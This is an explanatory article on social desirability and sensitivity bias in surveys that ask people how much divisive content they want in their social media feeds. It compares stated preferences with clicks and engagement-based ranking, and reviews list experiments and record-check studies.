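# Social desirability bias in surveys about divisive content, and indirect ways of eliciting candid preferences

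## What surveys about divisive content try to measure

Social desirability bias is a systematic survey error that arises when respondents give the answers they expect other people to approve of. For example, a survey might ask, "How much divisive content do you want in your social media feed?" Divisive content means posts that set groups against each other, such as a hostile post about a rival party's supporters. Suppose most respondents choose "very little". People give this answer for quite different reasons, so a researcher can't conclude from it alone that most people dislike such posts, although that may be true.

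Respondents who say they want to see "very little" divisive content have different reasons. Some find hostile posts tiresome. Others enjoy them but give the polite answer because "divisive" is a negative word. Still others often read such posts but wish they didn't, so their answer describes the feed they would like to want. The acceptable answer is easy to guess. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports a survey of 511 Americans, who thought that divisive content goes viral but should not. A designer who removed hostile posts based on such answers would please the people who find them tiresome and disappoint those who were being polite, and the answers would not show how many people were in each group.

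### Stated, revealed and candid preferences

Surveys about divisive content mostly try to measure a person's candid preference, which is the answer they would give if no answer carried a social cost. Nobody can observe this preference directly. It is distinct from the person's stated preference, which is what they say they want to see, and their revealed preference, which is what their clicks, likes or viewing time suggest they want to see.

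People's candid preferences may not match their behaviour. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that viewing time is a poor guide to what people want, because a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true. So someone who clicks on angry posts and then asks for fewer of them may still be sincere.

Some researchers want to measure what people aspire to choose. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, treat stated preferences as a proxy for what users would choose after careful thought, and link them to "shoulds", choices that put long-term benefit ahead of immediate reward. An aspiration is a candid preference if the person would express it even with nobody listening, but someone who feigns it for the questionnaire can give the same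 answer.

Survey respondents may misreport their views for reasons other than wanting to look good to others. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, the political scientists Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) find the term "social desirability" imprecise because it doesn't specify who desires the answer or why the respondent should care. They prefer "sensitivity bias", which covers any error caused by a question's sensitivity. This includes social desirability bias, but also errors caused by the wish to protect one's self-image, fear that answers will reach an employer or a government, and discomfort with a topic that seems off limits, which may lead people to skip the question. In an anonymous online poll about feeds, the relevant motives are probably approval and self-image. A respondent whose government punishes dissent could have more urgent reasons to disown hostile political posts.

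For a yes-or-no question the definition is exact. Let π* be the true share of people who hold the preference, and π the share that the survey would find on average. The bias is then

δ = π − π*

and a negative value means that people underreport. If the only false answers come from people who deny a preference they hold, the size of the bias equals the true share multiplied by the rate of denial. Where half the population wants some divisive content and one in five of those people denies it, the survey finds 40 per cent instead of 50.

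This definition assumes that each respondent has one true value to report, as Blair and colleagues openly state. That assumption is doubtful for feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a feed they wanted on the platform Bluesky. Some then answered interview questions about choices and awkward cases they had not considered. Of these, 48 per cent preferred the feed built after the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their first description, and the rest were neutral. People who revised their descriptions without an interview split almost evenly. A first answer can therefore miss what a person wants because the person has not worked it out yet. This is measurement error but not sensitivity bias, so making the question more private would not reduce it.

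Studies also differ in what they count as divisive. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked readers how far a political post leaned left or right, and whether its author was expressing anger, frustration or hostility towards people on either side. In an experiment described in Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues track "intergroup, moralized, emotional" content, a related category that also covers outrage. Kim and colleagues study low-quality news, which they identify mainly by the reliability of the source. A hostile column in a reputable newspaper would be divisive but still count as high-quality, so findings about one of these categories apply only partly to another.

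### Origins in the psychology of the 1950s

The idea of social desirability bias began with personality tests. In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards asked one group of students to rate how desirable various traits were, and compared their ratings with the traits that a second group claimed for themselves. The more desirable a trait, the more likely students were to claim it. The relation was so close that Edwards questioned whether the self-descriptions measured personality at all. He later built a scale of 39 true-or-false items to measure people's tendency to describe themselves in desirable terms.

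Edwards had drawn his items from a clinical questionnaire, and in 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published an alternative meant to be free of any link with mental illness. Their 33 statements describe conduct that is culturally acceptable but unlikely to occur, so a person who claims a great deal of it is probably looking for approval. But some people do behave unusually well, and such a scale cannot distinguish them from people who only say they do. Someone who answers "very little" to a question about divisive content may likewise be telling the truth or looking for approval.

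Blair and colleagues trace social desirability as the standard explanation for misreporting back to 1954, and connect it with the sociologist Erving Goffman's argument in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) that people have an idea of how others see them and act to improve it. Later writers added self-deception. Nederhof's 1985 review, *Methods of coping with social desirability bias*, distinguished it from deception of others and found no method that dealt with both under all conditions. An anonymous form, for example, will not get respondents to report that they enjoy political pile-ons if they have never admitted it to themselves.

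### Who needs the answer

Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, which treats users' revealed preferences, meaning what they engage with, as their actual preferences. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked posts on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

To see what that does to a feed, the same researchers collected posts for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user with the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. For each post, users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly favoured the algorithm's selection (by 0.06 standard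 deviations), but they rated its political posts lower than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations).

Brady's group found a similar pattern on Bluesky, where it used its own algorithms to rank the feeds of 2,000 partisan users for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. According to Northwestern University, the engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with a chronological feed. After the election, users whose feed limited the influence of extreme accounts reported enjoying the platform more than users on the engagement-based feed. Designers therefore have a practical reason to look for an alternative to ranking by engagement, and the obvious candidate is what users say they want.

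Milli and colleagues simulated such a ranking. For each of about twenty posts, they asked readers, in effect, "do you want to be shown tweets like this?" and scored the reply 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The ten highest-scoring posts made up a new feed, which was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed had fewer posts attacking the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side made up 33 per cent of its political posts, compared with 34 per cent in Twitter's feed. So people will ask for a fair amount of divisive content, at least in a survey of this kind. The simulation cannot show how much more they would have asked for without fear of disapproval.

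Any bias in the answers would carry over into a ranking of this sort. When someone politely answers "no" but the candid answer is "yes", the post moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. Social desirability bias can change the order of posts because it lowers the scores of the ones people are embarrassed to want, whereas an error that lowered every score equally would leave the order unchanged. No platform can ask every user about every post, so it would have to train a model on a few people's answers to predict the rest, and the model would reproduce their bias in the feeds of people who were never surveyed.

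Platforms have begun to take requests in words. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook introduced a prompt on 13 October 2026 through which users can add or remove interests. Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals, Trattner notes, so a request does not simply override past behaviour. Meta's *User Control* page lists similar options for stating which topics one wants more or less of. With one of these, on Threads, a user writes "Dear Algo" followed by the request in a public post, and the feed changes for three days (Meta, 2026). Anyone who wants more posts mocking the other party therefore has to ask for them in front of an audience, which is far from a candid setting.

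### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Getting rid of bias usually makes estimates more variable, as a hypothetical poll shows. Suppose that 50 per cent of a population wants at least some divisive content. One method of asking gives 40 per cent every time researchers repeat the poll, which is 10 points too low. A second method is right on average, but gives 35 per cent half the time and 65 per cent the other half.

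The scatter is noise: random error that makes an estimate vary from sample to sample without pushing it in one direction. Its usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance between the estimates and their own mean. Mean squared error combines noise and bias in a single figure, the average squared distance between the estimates and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The formula follows from writing each error as the difference between the estimate and the method's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross-term. The cross-term averages to zero because deviations above and below an average cancel.

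| Method | Readings (per cent) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 points low | 40 | −10 | 0 | 100 | 10 points |
| Right on average | 35 or 65 | 0 | 225 | 225 | 15 points |
| Right on average, four times the respondents | 42.5 or 57.5 | 0 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 7.5 points |

With the smaller sample, the biased method comes closer to the truth every time. Quadrupling the number of respondents cuts the variance to a quarter, which makes the unbiased method more accurate. Extra respondents do not help the biased method, since they give the same polite answers as everyone else. A real survey using the biased method would also have a little sampling noise. With 1,000 respondents and a result near 40 per cent, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which raises the mean squared error from 100 to a little over 102. Almost all of the error would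 still be bias, which the survey's published margin of error would not include.

### Four families of remedy

The opening question is a direct question because it names the category and asks for the respondent's own preference. Researchers have developed four kinds of alternative. In an unlabelled task, respondents rate, choose or fund actual posts, and the researcher assigns the categories. An indirect question asks what other people think, want or do, and relies on projection, the tendency to use one's own views as a guide to other people's. In a persona task, respondents choose content for an invented person whom the researcher describes. Kim and colleagues used a persona task with unlabelled posts. The fourth kind hides individual answers. In a list experiment, for instance, respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them.

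## Why a direct question draws the acceptable answer

The category name in a direct question usually implies a judgement. Someone who enjoys a joke at the other party's expense would probably call it funny or true rather than divisive.

### Asking for a norm or a preference

*People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* used names of this kind in a survey of 511 Americans, a sample matched to the US population on age, gender and race or ethnicity. Respondents answered two questions about each type of content. The psychologist Steven Rathje, a co-author, paraphrases them on the Association for Psychological Science's podcast *Guilty as Charged*. One was whether the content does go viral, and the other was, "Do you think this type of content should go viral on social media?"

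Participants thought that divisive, negative and intensely emotional posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but was unlikely to. Rathje calls these gaps very large and the differences between the parties very small. Democrats thought slightly more negative content goes viral, and Republicans seemed slightly less worried about misinformation and conspiracy theories. Age, gender, race and time spent on social media also had little to do with the answers.

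Some of this agreement may come from the labels. Hardly anyone can favour spreading "misinformation", because the word implies that a story is false. People who share false stories often believe them, so they can sincerely oppose misinformation. Similarly, someone who likes posts attacking the other party may not consider them divisive, and so will honestly say that divisive posts should not spread.

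"Should this go viral?" is also a question about what ought to happen across a whole platform, whereas "Do you want to see this?" is about one person's feed. People can answer the two differently without lying. Someone may enjoy political insults but think they do harm when millions read them. Someone else may want vaccination advice to spread widely but not want to read it. The survey is therefore good evidence that Americans disapprove of the spread of divisive content, but much weaker evidence that they don't want any in their own feeds.

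But it does help predict which way people's answers about their own feeds will lean. Respondents who have to guess what a stranger would think of liking hostile posts will probably guess disapproval, and based on these results, they would usually be right.

### Four conditions for a biased answer

A norm alone doesn't make people misreport. Blair and colleagues propose a "social reference theory", under which a respondent's answer suffers from sensitivity bias if and only if four conditions hold:

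1. The respondent has somebody in mind while answering. This "social referent" can be a person, a group, an organisation or the respondent.
2. The respondent believes that the referent can work out the answer, at least roughly.
3. The respondent has a belief about which answer the referent prefers.
4. The respondent expects a cost, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence, for giving a different one.

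All four concern what the respondent thinks, which may be mistaken. Blair and colleagues show, for instance, that participants in the Afrobarometer, a series of surveys in African countries, had very different ideas about who was behind it, so two people can answer the same question with different audiences in mind.

For a question about wanting divisive posts, the conditions might work out like this:

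| Possible referent | Can the referent learn the answer? | Answer the respondent expects the referent to prefer | Expected cost of a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Yes, immediately | "Very little" | Embarrassment |
| University running an anonymous online survey | Not if the respondent trusts the promise of anonymity | "Very little" | Slight or none |
| Partisan friend looking on | Yes | "Plenty", if the posts attack the other party | Looking soft or disloyal |
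| Platform asking inside its app | Yes | Unclear | Probably none |
| The respondent | Always | Whatever fits their self-image | Loss of self-respect |

When a platform asks, a false answer has a price: the person gets a feed they do not want.

The bias can run in the other direction when a partisan friend is present. Blair and colleagues note that people may hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others, and the same is surely true of contempt for a rival party. Someone whose friends swap clips that humiliate opposing politicians might exaggerate their own appetite for such clips if one of those friends is sitting beside them as they fill in the survey.

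The bias is the reported share minus the true share, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Let π* again be the true share who want some divisive content. Let *b* be the proportion of those people who deny it, and *a* the proportion of everyone else who falsely claim it. Then

δ = a(1 − π*) − bπ*

Suppose that half the population wants some divisive content, that 20 per cent of these people deny it, and that 10 per cent of the others pretend to want it. The denials lower the measured share by 10 points and the false claims raise it by 5, so the survey estimate is 45 per cent, a bias of −5 points. But 15 per cent of respondents have answered falsely. If both proportions were 20 per cent, the bias would be zero, although one respondent in five would have answered falsely. A pollster who needs only the overall share could accept this, but a platform that set each person's feed by their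 answer would get a fifth of the feeds wrong.

Some evidence suggests that answers depend on whose disapproval a respondent might face, not just on the topic. Stocké (2007), in *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability Bias*, describes a study in which adolescents reported on their smoking by telephone. Some spoke to an interviewer and could be overheard, while others answered recorded questions by pressing keys. Those who used the keys were more likely to admit to smoking, and the difference was greater among adolescents whose parents strongly disapproved of it.

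Stocké's own theory makes a similar prediction in the form of a product. The incentive to give the desirable answer is

need for approval × chance that others perceive the answer × difference in desirability between the answers

The first two terms run from 0 to 1. The last runs from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the direction of the bias. Someone with a strong need for approval (1) who is talking to an interviewer (1) and thinks that wanting divisive posts looks fairly bad (−0.6) has an incentive of −0.6 to admit to it. If any term is zero, the product is zero, so a person who has no need for approval, answers in complete privacy or thinks the answers look equally acceptable should tell the truth.

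To test this, Stocké had interviewers ask 150 people in a German metropolitan area ten questions about foreigners. The respondents also rated how embarrassing it would be to voice each opinion to a stranger on a train, and completed a scale measuring their need for approval. As predicted, their answers depended on the combination of all three factors. Only 31 per cent of the people approached took part, which matters less for a test of this kind than for an estimate of what Germans think. The subject was also much more sensitive than the contents of a feed.

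The product formula and social reference theory make different predictions about anonymous surveys. Under Stocké's formula, respondents with complete privacy have no incentive to misreport, because the formula covers only other people's approval. Blair and colleagues allow respondents to be their own referents, so some bias can remain even in private. If they are right, a promise of anonymity will make answers about divisive content more candid only among people who were worried about what someone else would think.

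In Stocké's study, a second sample of 106 people, drawn in the same way, answered the same ten questions without first rating how embarrassing the opinions were. On four questions, they gave significantly less positive answers about foreigners than the first sample did. Thinking about what is acceptable may have pushed the first group towards acceptable answers. A survey that asks whether divisive content should spread, and then whether the respondent wants any, could have the same effect.

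The agreement that Rathje and colleagues found between Democrats and Republicans may mean that the two groups have the same view, or that they feel the same pressure. Blair and colleagues point out that when two groups shade their answers by the same amount, the biases cancel out of the comparison. The difference between the groups is still correct, but the level reported for each is wrong.

### What a gap between words and clicks can mean

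If someone asks for fewer hostile posts in a survey and then clicks on them, the clicks don't necessarily show that the answer was false, though many people assume they do. Rathje recounts a case, first reported by the *New York Times*, that seems to support this assumption. Facebook asked users which posts were "bad for the world", trained a program to recognise such posts, and showed them lower in people's feeds. People then spent less time on Facebook, and its executives decided not to adopt the change. This could easily be taken as evidence that users had wanted the posts all along.

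That conclusion assumes people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges by how fast the chips disappear can't tell which, and may make things worse by refilling the bowl.

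Their model divides the user of a platform into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post there is also a probability 1 − *q* that the reflective self will get nothing from any further posts. Until then a post is worth *v* on average. For every post, the user gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

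On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts. Once it has had enough, the user still reads another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on impulse. Provided that the user opens the app at all, the expected value of a session is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

Take made-up values of *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and let the posts become steadily more gripping:

| Chance that a post hooks the user (*p*) | Posts read per session | Posts read on impulse after having had enough | Value of the session |
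|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 if the user came | 9 | −4, so the user stays away |

Sessions get longer as they get less valuable, until the user quits. Until then, a designer who looked only at time spent would see only progress. A user in the third row who says in a survey that they want fewer gripping posts is telling the truth, whatever their clicks suggest.

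The model shows that people can answer honestly and still behave in ways that contradict their answers. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is the real one, but a critic could reply that the self who enjoys a fight is as real as the one who later regrets it.

Weak self-control is only one way to get there. People may also click without thinking, a possibility that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, raise against systems that predict clicks in the hope of finding preferences. They may deceive themselves about their habits. Or they may sincerely wish that they wanted better things, as someone might wish to be the kind of person who reads long reports on housing policy. Each explanation predicts something different:

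| Explanation of the gap | What we should observe if it is true |
|---|---|
| Misreporting to please others | Answers move towards the clicks when respondents have more privacy. Slowing down the choices makes little difference. |
| Inattention | Choices move towards the answers when people slow down or get a reminder. People remember poorly what they clicked on. |
| Weak self-control | People know what they are doing and regret it. They choose differently when they plan their feed in advance, and welcome tools that remove the temptation. |
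| Self-deception | More privacy makes no difference. People underestimate how many hostile posts they open, and a log of their activity surprises them. |
| Sincere wish to want better things | People readily admit the gap. More privacy makes no difference, and they may pick the hostile posts even when planning ahead. |

Varying how privately people answer is the most useful test for social desirability bias because privacy should change their answers but not their behaviour. The test will miss self-deception, which also counts as sensitivity bias. Blair and colleagues note that ordinary forgetting does not count, even if it produces the same wrong answer. Asking about innocuous clicks as well could distinguish forgetting from self-deception. People who merely forget should recall clicks on recipes as poorly as clicks on insults, while self-deception should affect only their recall of the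 insults.

These explanations can also be true of the same person, since weak self-control explains what a user clicks on but not why they give a polite answer. Some people may also answer surveys carelessly, which would weaken the link between what they say and what they do but wouldn't by itself make their answers more respectable.

### Fast and slow choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether haste increases favouritism towards one's own group. In their laboratory experiment, people chose between films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested that they belonged either to the participant's own group or to another. Participants tended to prefer recommendations from their own group, and those randomly assigned to choose in a hurry did so more strongly. Since the two sets of participants differed only in how much they had to rush, some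 of the favouritism came from the way they chose, as one would expect from inattention.

The researchers then looked at two of Facebook's algorithms in the United States. News Feed learns from quick reactions to friends' posts, and People You May Know learns from more deliberate decisions about whom to add as a friend. Users said how much they had wanted to see each post. Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of another race lower. Posts in the least wanted quarter by friends of the user's own race ranked nearly as high as posts in the next quarter up by friends of another race. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know. The results were similar in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

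One objection is that users might have exaggerated their interest in posts by friends of another race, in which case News Feed would simply be reflecting their candid tastes. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that anyone who exaggerated about posts should have exaggerated about potential friends too, yet the gap appeared only in News Feed. The second reply is a good one because it checks for the same bias in another set of answers, but it isn't conclusive. The two algorithms differ in more than the speed of the choices they learn from, as the researchers acknowledge, and people may find it easier to be candid about a stranger they don't want to befriend than about a friend they don't want to hear from.

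The experiment and the audits concern favouritism towards one's own group, so they provide no direct evidence about an appetite for hostile posts. But they make it harder to treat quick clicks as a person's considered view.

### News choices behind a cover story

To compare what people say with what they do fairly, researchers need to observe behaviour that is free of self-presentation. Volunteers who know that a laboratory is recording their reading may choose the worthy article. Trussler and Soroka (2013), in *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, avoided this problem with a cover story. They told students at McGill University in Montreal that the study would track their eye movements while they watched television news. The students first spent a few minutes reading whatever they liked on a news page, supposedly to calibrate the equipment. The researchers switched on the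 webcam lights to make this convincing, but they were only recording which stories the students opened.

Each student saw 30 headlines, drawn at random from 50 about Canadian politics, and opened about three. Coders had rated each headline negative, neutral or positive. Afterwards, the students said whether they agreed that the media were "too negative and cynical about politicians and politics", and whether they would like more or less coverage of polls and political competition.

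Trussler and Soroka's evidence for a general taste for negative news is thin, though they conclude that people select it regardless of what they say they prefer. By the counts in the paper, the students opened 141 of 1,483 negative headlines (9.5 per cent, although the paper gives 10.5), 108 of 1,275 positive ones (8.5 per cent) and 66 of 601 neutral ones (11 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for topic, position on the page and reading time, the odds of opening a clearly positive story were about 24 per cent lower than for a clearly negative one, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Coverage of political competition, which they had also expected to attract readers, did worse than coverage of policy.

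They also found that stated preferences did not predict choices. Students who complained about negativity were no less likely to open negative stories. But the estimate is imprecise because the study had only about a hundred students. The odds ratio for how far the effect of tone varied with the stated view was 1.05, where 1 means no relation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 2. They could therefore easily have missed a substantial link between what students said and what they chose.

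The question about negativity has the same weakness as the "should go viral" question, because it asks for an opinion about the media. A student can think the press is too cynical and still want to read about a scandal, perhaps for good reason. Canadian students opened negative stories more often than positive ones, while foreign students did not. Trussler and Soroka suggest that bad news about a country's politics is more useful to people who have a stake in it. Someone who reads bad news to stay informed but would like there to be less of it isn't being dishonest or losing control.

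The cover story protected the students' choices but not their survey answers, so polite answers may have contributed to any gap. The researchers would have had to vary the survey's privacy as well to measure that contribution.

### Hiding toxic posts

If people truly dislike hostile posts, removing them might make a platform more attractive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, reports an experiment that hid such posts on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube. The 742 participants, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements, installed a desktop browser extension. After a two-week baseline, the extension began, without notice, to hide toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, and continued for six weeks. "Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid any text that its software predicted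 at least three in ten human raters would call toxic, about 7 per cent of what these users would have seen.

They used the platforms less. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 per cent. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter.

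If time spent measures what people want, the users had lost something they valued. Beknazar-Yuzbashev argues against this reading with the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist opening the comments underneath. A follow-up experiment looked for such people by varying the toxicity of posts shown to 4,120 participants. It measured whether they clicked to see the comments and how much money they would require to do a later task with similar posts. The payment measure doesn't rely on clicks or on opinions that people can state without consequence. Someone who only pretends to dislike hateful posts has no reason to charge extra for reading them, and risks losing the work by doing so.

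Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18 per cent increase relative to the average. They also seemed to want more money to deal with a hateful post than with a similar neutral one, though the evidence is only suggestive. So hateful posts may attract clicks from people who would rather avoid them. Profanity made no significant difference to the payment people asked for. They found the profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version, but the hateful post less entertaining than its neutral counterpart.

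A survey that asked about "toxic posts" would combine hateful and profane posts. Respondents could truthfully say they dislike such posts, thinking of the hateful ones, and still enjoy the profane ones. The label would then cause the gap between their answers and their clicks. Neither experiment asked people how much toxic content they wanted and compared each person's answer with their behaviour, so neither directly tested whether people misreport.

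### Stated values and different kinds of engagement

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared statements and behaviour in the same people. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, who described their personal values using a standard list of 19, including tradition, caring and concern for nature. The participants also installed a browser extension that collected their feeds, and a language model classified each post by which of these values it expressed.

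For each user, the researchers correlated the order of importance the person gave to the 19 values with the order in which the values appeared in various sets of posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The posts from accounts that people followed agreed moderately with their stated values, at 0.30 for members of both parties. The posts that X's algorithm favoured tended to go against them, at −0.15 overall. The users' own behaviour fell on both sides:

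| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Whether people act on their words therefore depends on which actions one counts. Likes and reposts matched what users said about themselves, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue, which doesn't mean they want more such posts. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learns from these arguments to show people, especially Democrats, more of what they object to.

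They have not tested that mechanism, and the data on individual behaviour are sparse, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies were 6.8 per cent of all engagement, which suggests there were only about 65. The partisan difference in what the algorithm favours is better supported because it appeared again in a replication, where the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

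Likes and reposts that match users' stated values don't prove that users described those values honestly. Reposts are visible to a user's followers, so someone who wants to look caring can claim caring values in a survey and repost caring messages too. The agreement is strongest for reposts, as we would expect if people were trying to look good, but also if they repost only what they really stand behind.

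In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) claim that widely shared content is often not widely liked. This seems to conflict with the close fit these figures show between people's values and their reposts. Both can be true if the people who make a post go viral are not typical of those who see it. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes and reposts across the platform matched participants' values less well than the posts those participants had liked and reposted themselves. Divisive posts may therefore go viral in a country where most people say they shouldn't partly because the people who spread them are not the ones who object.

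## How large the bias is

No study appears to have measured how much people understate their desire for divisive posts, so any estimate has to come from research on other subjects. Researchers measure social desirability bias in three main ways: they check what people say against records of what they did, compare answers to direct questions with the results of list experiments, or vary how much respondents feel they are being observed and see whether their answers change.

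### Checking answers against records

Records can show who answered falsely, as well as how many people did. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare each person's answer with their record. It looks at two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of people who did something but deny it, and the false positive rate is the share who did not do it but say they did.

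The errors tend to favour respectable answers, which carelessness alone would not explain. People falsely deny disapproved behaviour, such as smoking during pregnancy or cheating in an online game, far more often than they falsely admit to it. They also falsely claim approved behaviour, such as voting or getting vaccinated, more often than they falsely deny it. The worst case in the review is a study of Ugandan businesses, where 85 per cent of tax evaders denied evading tax. By contrast, Kleven (2022) compared five decades of Norwegian election surveys with the official register of who voted and found that 96 per cent of the answers were correct.

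A high rate of denial does not necessarily mean a large bias in the overall result. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of research on misreporting, finds that its extent depends partly on whether a respondent has anything embarrassing to report. When few people do, even widespread lying barely changes the total. The table gives the bias in percentage points for different rates of denial:

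| True share | One in ten denies it | Half deny it | 85 per cent deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | −0.4 | −2 | −3.4 |
| 20 per cent | −2 | −10 | −17 |
| 50 per cent | −5 | −25 | −42.5 |

A bias of three percentage points could mean that nearly everyone with a rare habit denies it, or that a small share of people with a common habit do. A taste for divisive posts may well be common, in which case a modest rate of denial would bias survey estimates more than it does for tax evasion.

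Researchers could use a platform's logs to check people's answers about their behaviour, such as how many hostile posts they opened last week. But no record exists of what people really want, and their clicks are a poor measure of it.

### Comparing direct questions with list experiments

To measure the bias in reported attitudes, researchers usually compare a direct question with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer in a count. Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017. They found 487 and obtained both a list estimate and a direct answer for 285. They analysed the 264, from 92 papers, in which researchers had expected a bias in a particular direction.

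For each experiment, Blair, Coppock and Moor subtracted the list estimate from the direct estimate, so a negative result suggests underreporting and a positive one suggests overreporting. The figures below include the corrections in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which fixes ten misstated numbers in the article's text and one sentence that relied on them. The corrections don't change the article's conclusions.

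| Topic | Expected error | Average bias (points) | 95 per cent interval for the average | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Underreporting | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 | 19 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14.2 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Voting | Overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
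| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +3.8 | −2.4 to +9.5 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Negative attitudes to gay people | Underreporting | −1.0 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Positive attitudes to gay people | Overreporting | −1.8 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
| All topics | Underreporting | −3.5 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Overreporting | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

If a list experiment found that 30 per cent of voters had sold their votes, typically about 22 per cent would admit it when asked directly. The bias is largest in questions about support for authoritarian regimes, where criticising the government might lead to prison.

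On average, slightly more people expressed racist attitudes openly than list experiments indicated, the opposite of what researchers expected. But the interval includes zero, so there may be no difference. Blair and colleagues suggest that respondents may really hold the views they report, or that the list did not make them feel any safer. The average also combines differences in opposite directions. In a 1994 American survey, people seemed to underreport racist views on policy by about 10 points, but to overreport objections to interracial dating or a black family next door by about the same amount.

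Blair and colleagues conclude that these biases are typically smaller than 10 points. That is true of most topics in the table, but not of the average for overreporting, which includes the 21 experiments on support for authoritarian regimes. People would be expected to underreport wanting divisive posts, so the average for underreporting, −3.5 points, is more relevant.

The bias on a single new topic could be far from that average. Blair and colleagues also estimated how much the true bias varies between settings. Among topics that people were expected to underreport, half of the biases should lie between −11 and +4 points, and 95 per cent between −26 and +19. The range for vote selling alone is −24.9 to +8.1 points.

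The small averages are also weaker evidence of honesty than they seem, because list experiments are so noisy that they often miss a moderate bias. Blair and colleagues say that in most cases they can rule out an average bias of 10 or 15 points, but not a smaller one. They conclude that social pressure explains at most a small part of the false claims to have voted, and that memory explains the rest. But in 1952, 74 per cent of respondents to the first American National Election Study said they had voted, 11 points more than the official turnout of 63 per cent. Their best estimate of the bias for voting is 7 points, which would account for more than half of a gap that size, and the interval is wide enough to account for all of it or none.

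The estimates from list experiments may also be wrong. The method works only if people count honestly and if adding the sensitive item does not change their answers about the others. Of 166 experiments with enough data to test the second assumption, 160 passed, though researchers may not have published the failures. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that compared list experiments with individual records, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question. Among the Ugandan businesses, about 18 per cent of the reports of tax evasion from the list were false, compared with 5 per cent of those from the direct question, apparently because the task confused people. In the other study, on voting, people seemed to give a plausible number without working through the list. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from confusion.

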